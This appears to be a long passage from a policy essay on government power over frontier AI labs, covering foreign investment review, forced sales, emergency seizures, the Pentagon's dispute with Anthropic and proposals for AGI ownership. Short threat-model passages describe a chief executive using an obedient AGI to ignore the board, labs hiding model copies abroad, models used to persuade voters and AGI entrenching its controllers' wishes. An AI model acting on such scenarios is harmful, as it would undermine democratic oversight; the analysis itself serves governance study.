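A rescue also needs money that the government is allowed to spend. In 2009 the Treasury drew on a $700 billion fund that Congress had created the previous autumn for the financial crisis. Without a similar fund, a president would have to get Congress to approve the money before the lab ran out of cash.

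## Foreign investment review and forced sales

A government may block a lab's sale to a foreign buyer, even if a bankruptcy judge has approved it as the best bid or the founders have agreed to it because they trust the buyer. Many countries now screen foreign investment for risks to national security. Some can also undo a purchase years later, which lets a state remove an owner who has broken no law.

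### How CFIUS works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine senior officials led by the treasury secretary, screens foreign investment under a section of the Defense Production Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), its powers cover any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Since a 2018 reform, they also cover some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

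Reporting a deal to CFIUS is mostly voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to do it, because the government can review an unreported deal at any time. Once the committee clears a deal, the government normally can't reopen it unless the companies lied or broke a condition.

A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, so the whole process should take at most 120 days. Companies that need longer can withdraw and file again, which restarts the review period. CFIUS reported that parties withdrew 61 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them.

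The committee can also clear a deal on conditions. It may require the company to keep certain technology from the investor, keep its operations in the United States or accept a government-approved security officer. It can have the foreign owner's votes placed in a trust or given to approved proxies, so the investor keeps the profits but someone else chooses the directors. In 2025 about 12% of notices ended with conditions. Companies abandoned seven deals because the committee could find no workable conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed.

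The president can block a deal, or order a buyer to sell, if there is credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security and no other law deals adequately with the risk. Presidents used this power 11 times between 1990 and April 2026. Nine of the buyers were Chinese or had Chinese backers. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) counts four presidential decisions in 2024 and 2025 and considers bad outcomes more common than at any time since the 2018 reform.

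Courts can do little about a president's decision to force a sale. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. By law, courts may not review the president's decision, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* that Ralls could still argue that the procedure was unfair. It then dismissed that argument, and an appeals court reversed the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Henderson, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). The appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton.

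Ralls later settled and sold the wind farms. The ruling may help few other buyers, because most companies notify CFIUS before they complete a deal, when the buyer does not yet own anything (Debevoise & Plimpton, *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process*, 2014). Under the ruling, a foreign buyer that already owned an AI lab could demand to see some of the evidence, but no judge would decide whether the president had exaggerated the danger.

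### Britain, the Netherlands and China

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, a buyer needs approval before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including parts of AI. A purchase made without approval is void. The act also applies to British buyers, so the government could use it to stop a domestic takeover of a lab, whereas CFIUS would have no power to examine a domestic takeover in the United States.

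The Netherlands has screened purchases of vital infrastructure and sensitive technology since June 2023, and can look back at deals made since September 2020.

China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, runs security reviews of foreign investment with the commerce ministry, and companies cannot appeal the result. In August 2020, while the United States was first trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technology exports. Since then, TikTok's Chinese parent has needed Beijing's permission to sell the software that chooses which videos people see.

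### Qualcomm and Grindr

Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, made a hostile bid of about $117 billion for the American chip designer Qualcomm and nominated candidates for Qualcomm's board. Qualcomm quietly asked CFIUS to look into the bid. Two days before shareholders were due to vote on the board in March 2018, the committee told Qualcomm to postpone the meeting. A week later President Trump blocked the takeover and barred all 15 of Broadcom's candidates from standing for the board.

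CFIUS was mainly worried about how Broadcom would run Qualcomm. It expected Broadcom to cut research spending, which could let the Chinese company Huawei lead in 5G mobile networks. An American bidder with the same plans would have faced no such review, and Broadcom was weeks away from moving its legal home to the United States. A board that wants to keep its job can therefore use a bidder's foreign nationality to block a takeover, as it might use a poison pill.

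The Chinese games company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two stages, in 2016 and 2018, for about $245 million and did not notify CFIUS. The committee later objected because a Chinese owner could gain access to Americans' personal data (Jackson, 2020, *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*). Kunlun agreed to sell, and in 2020 it sold Grindr to a group of investors for about $608 million, more than double what it had paid. The American government made Kunlun give up ownership but let it choose the next owner, subject to approval.

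### TikTok

TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought Musical.ly, a video app based in Shanghai, in 2017 and later merged it into TikTok. CFIUS could review the purchase because Musical.ly also did business in the United States. In August 2020 Trump used his CFIUS powers to order ByteDance to give up the American business, but the government never enforced the order. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would face large fines for carrying TikTok. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December, according to Fortune (2024), and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on January 17, 2025.

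TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day on the weekend before Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He had promised during the campaign to save the app, and after taking office he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law that banned it unless ByteDance sold it. ByteDance completed a deal on January 22, 2026, and a new American company now runs the app in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together own 45% of that company.

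| | What the 2024 law says | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | January 19, 2025, plus one extension of up to 90 days | Trump postponed enforcement five times, for about a year in all |
| ByteDance's stake | Below 20% | 19.9% |
| Algorithm | No cooperation with ByteDance in running it | ByteDance still owns it and licenses it to the new company |
| Buyer | The president decides whether a sale meets the law's conditions | Trump approved a group that included political allies |
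| Payment to the government | None mentioned | About $10 billion, according to press reports |

The law constrained the result. Trump's 2020 order failed to produce a sale, while a statute that the Supreme Court had upheld reduced ByteDance to a minority owner. ByteDance's 19.9% stake also suggests that the negotiators took its 20% limit seriously.

The president mostly decided the timing. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* notes that the single extension required evidence of significant progress toward a lawful deal. Even with that extension, the deadline would have passed in April 2025. Apple, Google and Oracle kept serving TikTok because the administration promised not to penalize them. The maximum fine was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million American users. Companies that rely on such a promise have good reason to stay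 on friendly terms with whoever made it.

The law explains the choice of buyer and the price even less well. Vice President JD Vance valued the business at $14 billion, while many analysts had estimated $35 billion to $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The low figure may partly reflect the licensing fees that ByteDance will keep collecting. TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal* describes a Wall Street Journal report that the investors will also pay the government about $10 billion, of which $2.5 billion was due at closing. The price and fee total about $24 billion, well below the lowest analyst estimate. That may be why "not a single member balked", according to a person close to the talks quoted in OPB's *Trump’s TikTok deal payment criticized as ‘shakedown scheme’ by experts* (2025).

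Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors have challenged the deal in court. They allege that Trump turned down a lawful bid worth $6 billion more because the bidders had not supported him financially, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The government replies that they sued too late and have suffered no injury of their own that entitles them to sue. In July 2026 the court left the question of injury to the judges who will hear the full case, and it was still open in November. If the government wins on that question, it may be hard to find anyone who can make a president follow such a law.

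Trump's defenders can say that Congress left the president to judge whether a sale was good enough, and that shutting down an app used by half the country over a missed deadline would have helped nobody. That is a fair argument for a short delay, but it does not explain the fee. The law required ByteDance to give up its majority, while Trump decided when it did so, who replaced it and on what terms.

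The US government now treats TikTok as safe. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices did not cover the new version, because ByteDance no longer had a controlling stake (*DOJ clears TikTok for federal employees as Trump Cabinet joins app*, 2026). Most of the Cabinet planned to open accounts that week. In August the White House ended the ban (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026).

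### The golden share in U.S. Steel

President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, after CFIUS failed to agree on a recommendation. Trump had opposed the deal during the campaign, but he ordered a new review and approved the purchase in June. In return, Nippon Steel gave the government a golden share, a single share that carries special rights. The government paid nothing for it and receives no dividends.

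The share lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, shifting jobs abroad, cutting promised investment or closing some plants early. In September 2025, after the administration objected, the threat of a veto was enough to make U.S. Steel drop a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois.

U.S. Steel's charter names Trump personally. While he is president, he or someone he chooses exercises the veto. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments exercise it, so the veto survives a change of president, but more officials would probably have a say in its use.

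Golden shares can also limit who runs a company. Britain holds one in the arms maker BAE Systems, whose rules require the chief executive to be a British citizen. In China, a state-backed fund owns 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appoints one of its three directors. A state could use such a share in an AI lab to veto the export of model weights or the choice of a new chief executive. Each new head of government would inherit the veto, so voters could indirectly change who held it. But a president could also use it to demand favors from the lab.

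### Nexperia

Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and makes cheap, basic chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it before the Dutch investment screening law existed. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked a little-used 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, saying that technology and production might leave Europe. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's own executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. The court also put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer direct it.

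China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the minister suspended his order. The court's measures stayed in place, but Nexperia's Chinese business stopped taking instructions from its Dutch headquarters.

A year later the two sides were still fighting in the courts of both countries. A Chinese court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions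 on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that the ruling had no legal effect in China and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The officials appointed by the Dutch court are looking for investors who might buy a minority or majority stake in Nexperia (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations. In practice, the company has already split, with each government able to control only the people and factories on its own territory.

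### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports with little supervision. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan but laid off its Chinese staff in 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered Meta to reverse the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

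Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, which was formally Singaporean. Manus's founders were Chinese citizens, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so the founders and Meta both had a lot to lose by refusing to unwind the deal. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems from the beginning of June. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

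In August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told some users it would delete the data they had created since the day of the sale. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal a rare case of companies undoing a major international technology deal. However, the two companies had worked together for five months before Meta closed off its systems, and undoing the sale could not erase what Meta's engineers had learned. If Meta had bought a frontier lab, it could also have copied the model weights.

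### Who chooses the next owner

Governments mostly use screening laws to keep owners out, not to choose new ones. Blocking the bid for Qualcomm left its existing board in charge. Kunlun found Grindr's next owner, and the founders of Manus set out to buy their company back. TikTok is the exception, since Trump negotiated the sale himself and had to approve the buyer.

The power to refuse a sale also gives the president something to bargain with. Suppose a foreign buyer would pay up to $500 billion for an AI lab and the lab's owners would accept as little as $400 billion. The sale would make the two sides better off by a combined $100 billion, so they could give up almost that much for approval and still gain. The president could ask for money, as in the TikTok deal, or for a veto, as at U.S. Steel. The president could also ask for a say in what the lab trains its models to do.

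Such a bargain might stay secret. The law requires CFIUS to keep confidential what companies tell it and, with some exceptions, the fact that they filed. The president has to announce a decision to block a deal, but CFIUS can clear one on conditions that the public never sees. Those conditions can serve real security needs, such as keeping model weights in the United States. But if they gave the White House special access to a model, voters and rival parties might not find out.

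### Foreign investors in frontier labs

MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that bought part of TikTok, has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC has invested in Anthropic. The Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

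CFIUS can review a foreign investment that falls short of control if it gives the investor a board seat, access to private technical information or a part in important decisions at a company that handles sensitive technology or data. It usually cannot review a fund's purchase of a small stake that carries none of these rights. A state-owned fund generally has to file only if it takes at least 25% of the votes.

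If Gulf funds held a tenth of Anthropic's Class A shares, they would have about 5% of the general vote and no say over the trust's four directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still choose the board, however much the funds invested. These arrangements do more than CFIUS to keep foreign shareholders from choosing a lab's leaders. But if the special share held by Anthropic's founders lapsed, the funds' portion of the general vote would double to about 10% without their buying any more shares.

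Investors without voting rights can also influence a lab. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars a year for computers may hesitate to offend a fund that could pay for its next data center. CFIUS can examine the terms of an investment, but it has no power over a lab's desire for further funding. It also has little role in data centers abroad, such as the one OpenAI is planning in Abu Dhabi, where the main American control is over chip exports. If a lab kept its weights there, a dispute could resemble the one over Nexperia, with the company holding the access credentials and the host government holding the machines.

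American policy now aims to speed up approval for investors from friendly countries. The Treasury is testing a program in which frequent investors give CFIUS detailed information before they have a particular deal in mind. Emirati funds are likely candidates, since investors from the Emirates filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, more than investors from any other country except China and Japan. Faster approval makes sense for a fund that CFIUS knows well, but the fund's intentions depend on its government. A change of ruler in Abu Dhabi could alter those intentions without a sale of shares for CFIUS to review.

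## Government seizure of private firms in emergencies

Foreign investment review gives the US government no power over a lab with American owners and no sale pending. To take over such a lab, or dictate how it uses its models, a president would need other laws, most of which Congress wrote for factories, ships and telephone lines.

### The legal routes

A government can take over a firm most directly by using a statute that authorizes seizure. Under a 1934 law, the U.S. president can take over telephone and other wire networks during a war or when war threatens. A 1948 law lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. A court would have to decide whether either law covers a trained model.

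The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's, though it does not let the president seize the company. Willfully refusing is a crime, and a company that complies is protected from lawsuits over other contracts it breaks as a result. The president can also control how firms distribute scarce materials and services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might use this power to reserve so much computing capacity for a government project that no other lab could train a frontier model. Those labs would remain privately owned but could not compete. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The government could also more easily demand a model that a lab already sells than a new version with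 the refusals removed, because the act's rules let a company reject an order for a service it does not provide.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the government freeze foreign-owned property and block dealings with foreigners once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. A president could use it to cut a foreign fund off from its shares in a lab, but it gives little power over American owners. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

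If the government takes private property, the Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation, which normally means the market price. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, buying the company would cost nearly as much as a year of US military spending, and Congress would have to approve the money. Taking only the model weights might not be much cheaper, because they account for most of a lab's value and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as property.

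Secrecy orders cost the government less than seizing a firm, but they are narrower. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defense agency objects. About 6,000 such orders are in force. A lab can avoid them by not applying for patents. Export controls are harder to avoid, because the Commerce Department can require a license before a company shares technology with foreigners, even inside the United States. The export control statute also bars most ordinary court challenges.

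### The steel mills in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike for higher pay. The steel companies refused to grant the raise a federal wage board had recommended unless the government let them raise prices. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman said a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf.

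Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under a 1947 labor law. Instead, he seized the mills, and his lawyers argued that the Constitution itself gave him that power as chief executive and commander in chief. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said it could overrule him, but Congress did nothing.

The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither allowed this seizure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, arguing that a president facing an emergency could keep the mills open until Congress acted. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

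Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson than on Black's. Jackson agreed with the result but thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done. The last column of the table below applies his three categories to AI.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its strongest | A priority order for a model the lab already sells |
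| Neither allowed nor forbidden it | Uncertain, and dependent on events | An order placing federal security staff inside a lab |
| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | At its weakest | A takeover by executive order after Congress had refused to allow one |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already covered the subject in three laws and Truman had used none of them. Black's opinion also stressed that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labor disputes. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A court might therefore put a presidential takeover of an AI lab in the third category too. But silence from Congress can also help a president. In 1981 the Supreme Court applied Jackson's framework and let the president suspend Americans'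 legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements.

### Seizures that stood

Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government ran them until March 1920. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt seized dozens of plants and mines, usually to end labor disputes. Congress expressly authorized such seizures in June 1943. The following April, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after the company defied a federal labor board. When the government seized more of the company's stores that December, a trial judge ruled against the seizure, but an appeals court upheld it. The Supreme Court never decided the case, because the army had already returned the property.

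Roosevelt's seizure of a California aircraft factory in June 1941 was closer to Truman's because the country was not yet at war and Congress had not clearly approved it. Jackson had defended the seizure as Roosevelt's attorney general. When Truman's lawyers reminded him of this in 1952, he replied that the cases differed and that he would not treat his past advocacy as a precedent.

Congress backed most of the seizures that stood. They were also temporary and usually left the existing managers in place. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, and the companies then recovered them intact. An AI lab's owners might also get their lab back, but in 55 days officials could make many copies of its model weights. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but nobody has a reliable way to verify that every copy of a model is gone (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

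### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models under a contract that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused on February 26. He said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force the limits out of the contract. He called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

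The administration chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. But he also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

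Anthropic sued on March 9, and had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws, each with its own route for appeals. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on March 26 and set it aside on August 27, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

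The laws in the two cases differ, which makes the results less contradictory, but the judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both ruled for the Pentagon, while Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk. Every lab has that ability. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

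The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that an army cannot easily rely on a supplier that may object to a lawful mission. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to the administration, but agrees that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. The Pentagon could have met the concern by ending the contract, but it went further and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic. The company told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

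The D.C. Circuit had not decided by mid-November whether all its judges would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Hegseth tried to change one part of Anthropic's control over Claude, the right to decide what the model may be used for. He never took the model's weights or replaced the company's leaders. Anthropic kept the right to set those terms but lost a customer, and every other lab learned what it might lose by refusing.

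### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

Trump's June 2026 order asks labs to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

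An export rule can also cut off Americans' access to a model. A company with millions of online users may not be able to tell which are foreign, and if it cannot get a license quickly, its safest choice is to shut the model off for everyone.

A short delay can be justified if a new model might help attackers break into hospitals or power grids. But a law on such delays could set a test for dangerous models, a deadline and a right of appeal. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, which makes it hard to check whether officials treat rival labs alike. A lab that depends on officials' goodwill for every release may also hesitate to refuse officials' other requests.

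### Buying shares

A government can gain influence by becoming a shareholder. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Tan met Trump four days later and kept his job. On August 22, Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion, which came mostly from grants the company had already won but not yet received.

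When buying its stake in Intel, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the purchase formally entrenched Intel's managers. The president's earlier public demand for a resignation probably influenced them more than the government's votes will. A similar stake in Anthropic or OpenAI would not let the government choose the board, because the voting arrangements give that power to others. But the government would profit when the lab did well, which might make it slower to restrain a risky but lucrative model.

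### How often the government has controlled new technologies

Past inventions give a rough idea of how likely the US government is to control the first AGI. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023, including the car, the digital computer and the laser. The US government controlled about 7.7 of the 27.5 cases, or 28%, where control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and use. The counts include fractions because several groups developed some of the technologies. The digital computer, for example, counts as one-third government-controlled.

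| Technologies | Cases | Share under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| From other years | 12 | 19% |
| Costing at least $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 24% |

AGI is expensive, so the costly projects may be a better guide. Counting each of them three times raises the overall figure to 31%. But there are only eight, and moving one from government to private control would cut the government-controlled share of them from 38% to 25%. The whole list is also not a random sample, since it leaves out major technologies such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even if it were, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 47%.

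The list also contains few precedents for seizure. Governments usually controlled a technology because they had paid for it from the start, as with the atomic bomb, whereas private companies already lead in AI. This difference should lower the estimate for a government-built project, but it does not rule out a late takeover.

### Is a company the safer holder?

One argument for leaving AGI in private hands is that a government can restrain a company that abuses it, whereas there may be nobody to restrain a government. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar set out the premise in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They argue that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its own government starts with much greater force,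 can monitor it and can take it over.

MacAskill and Hadshar do not conclude that companies should build AGI. They point out that nobody designed corporate governance to handle political power, and that a chief executive with an obedient AGI might ignore the board. They also expect the government to step in eventually, and would rather it planned a project with other democracies than improvised one alone. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project of this kind, but worries that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would.

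The case against a purely American government project is stronger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises Davidson's worry that merging the labs would remove outside checks, and adds that it would tie the remaining project closely to the president. The paper concludes, with little confidence, that a merger would do more harm than good.

The argument from state override depends on a few quantities. Let m be the chance that a private lab's leaders try to abuse an AGI, and s the chance that the state stops them. Let w be the chance that the state takes over a well-run lab for bad ends of its own. The total risk under private control is then

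m(1 − s) + (1 − m)w

If m is 20%, s is 70% and w is 5%, the risk is 10%, so private control is safer than a government project if that project has more than a 10% chance of going wrong. These numbers are invented, but the argument is sensitive to them. The risk rises to 18% if s falls to 30%, or if s stays at 70% and w rises to 15%.

### Bostrom's investor-owned AGI

Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more listed companies, open to investors worldwide, build AGI under the law of a host country. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government could block a dangerous product or stop the development of stronger models, but it would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreign investors to sell their shares.

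Bostrom expects people to defend what they own, so politicians, pension funds and foreign states with shares in the company would have a reason to oppose its seizure. China might also feel less pressure to race if it could own part of the winner. For extra security, the company could put data centers and copies of the weights abroad, or install remote switches. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed signatures from at least four to keep running, any six could shut the machines down by withholding their signatures.

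The proposal also creates what Bostrom calls a kind of dual veto, because a project goes ahead only if both the company and the government accept it. Suppose each independently approves 20% of harmful uses and refuses 10% of good ones. Only 4% of harmful uses then get through, but together they block 19% of good ones. A company's veto can easily fail when there are several labs, and Bostrom acknowledges that a rival may supply what one company refuses to. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of certain uses, but the Pentagon could turn to its competitors.

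Making seizure harder also weakens the override that is supposed to make private control safe. A government that can forbid a training run but cannot take over the lab has to rely on the lab's leaders to obey. If they had a secret copy of the model in a friendly country, a ban might achieve little. The switches could also let foreign governments stop a takeover that most Americans considered necessary.

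Wide share ownership may spread less power than it seems to. Bostrom compares an American government project with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. The government project scores about 0.96 worldwide because it leaves out 95.8% of humanity, while share ownership scores around 0.90 to 0.92. But votes at the existing labs are much more concentrated than shares. Someone in Kenya who bought Meta stock would get a share of the profits but no practical say in what Zuckerberg builds.

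### Too useful to seize

Barnett lists ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and two of them would also make a lab harder to take over. First, as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI, disrupting its supplier would do more harm. Second, AI companies can already influence politics by paying for lobbying, and they could also use their models to persuade voters.

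The Pentagon dispute offers some evidence for both sides. The department called Claude a significant risk but allowed itself up to 180 days to remove it, which suggests it already found the model hard to replace. Still, it was willing to give Claude up, and it had other suppliers. The override would matter most against a lab with no close competitor, but such a lab would also be in a much stronger position.

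An AI company's usefulness may attract a government seizure as well as deter one. Bostrom notes that an AI company with enormous profits and few employees would be a tempting political target, especially if voters blamed it for lost jobs. The risk that staff would walk out would also be less of a deterrent once the AGI could do the engineers' work.

A government can also fail to seize a lab in time if it does not know the lab has a dangerous model. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. These measures would raise s in the formula without making it easier to seize a well-run lab.

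### Who inherits the override

Whoever takes office as president in January 2029 will inherit any broad emergency power that a lab might welcome now because it trusts the current president. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that the risk of misuse, w, is already more than theoretical.

Congress could make the override safer by separating the power to stop a lab from the power to take it over. It could let a president pause a training run for 30 days without a vote, but require one before officials obtained the weights. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that, if the government takes over a lab, a board of technical experts have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model. The board would be a check only if the president could not dismiss its members for rejecting a step.

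## Whether AGI could end the need for succession

Laws can limit who takes over an AGI next, but those limits apply only if someone does. If the system could carry out its first controllers' wishes after their deaths, nobody would need to take over. That prospect is alarming because some of the worst regimes in history became milder only when their rulers died.

### Heirs who soften the program

The economist Bryan Caplan examined why totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of social life, have not lasted longer (Caplan 2008, *The totalitarian threat*). Military defeat ended Hitler's regime in under thirteen years. In the Soviet Union and China, the ruling party survived its leader's death, as ruling groups usually do, but its policies changed. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly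 normal lives. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that "succession is the key to longevity".

A regime could try to raise more faithful heirs by cutting them off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. If it lets them look abroad, they may see that people in freer countries are richer and happier, and lose faith. Caplan therefore most feared technology that solves the succession problem and a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. He put the chance of permanent totalitarianism arising within a thousand years at 5%, or about one in 20,000 per year. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers that too high.

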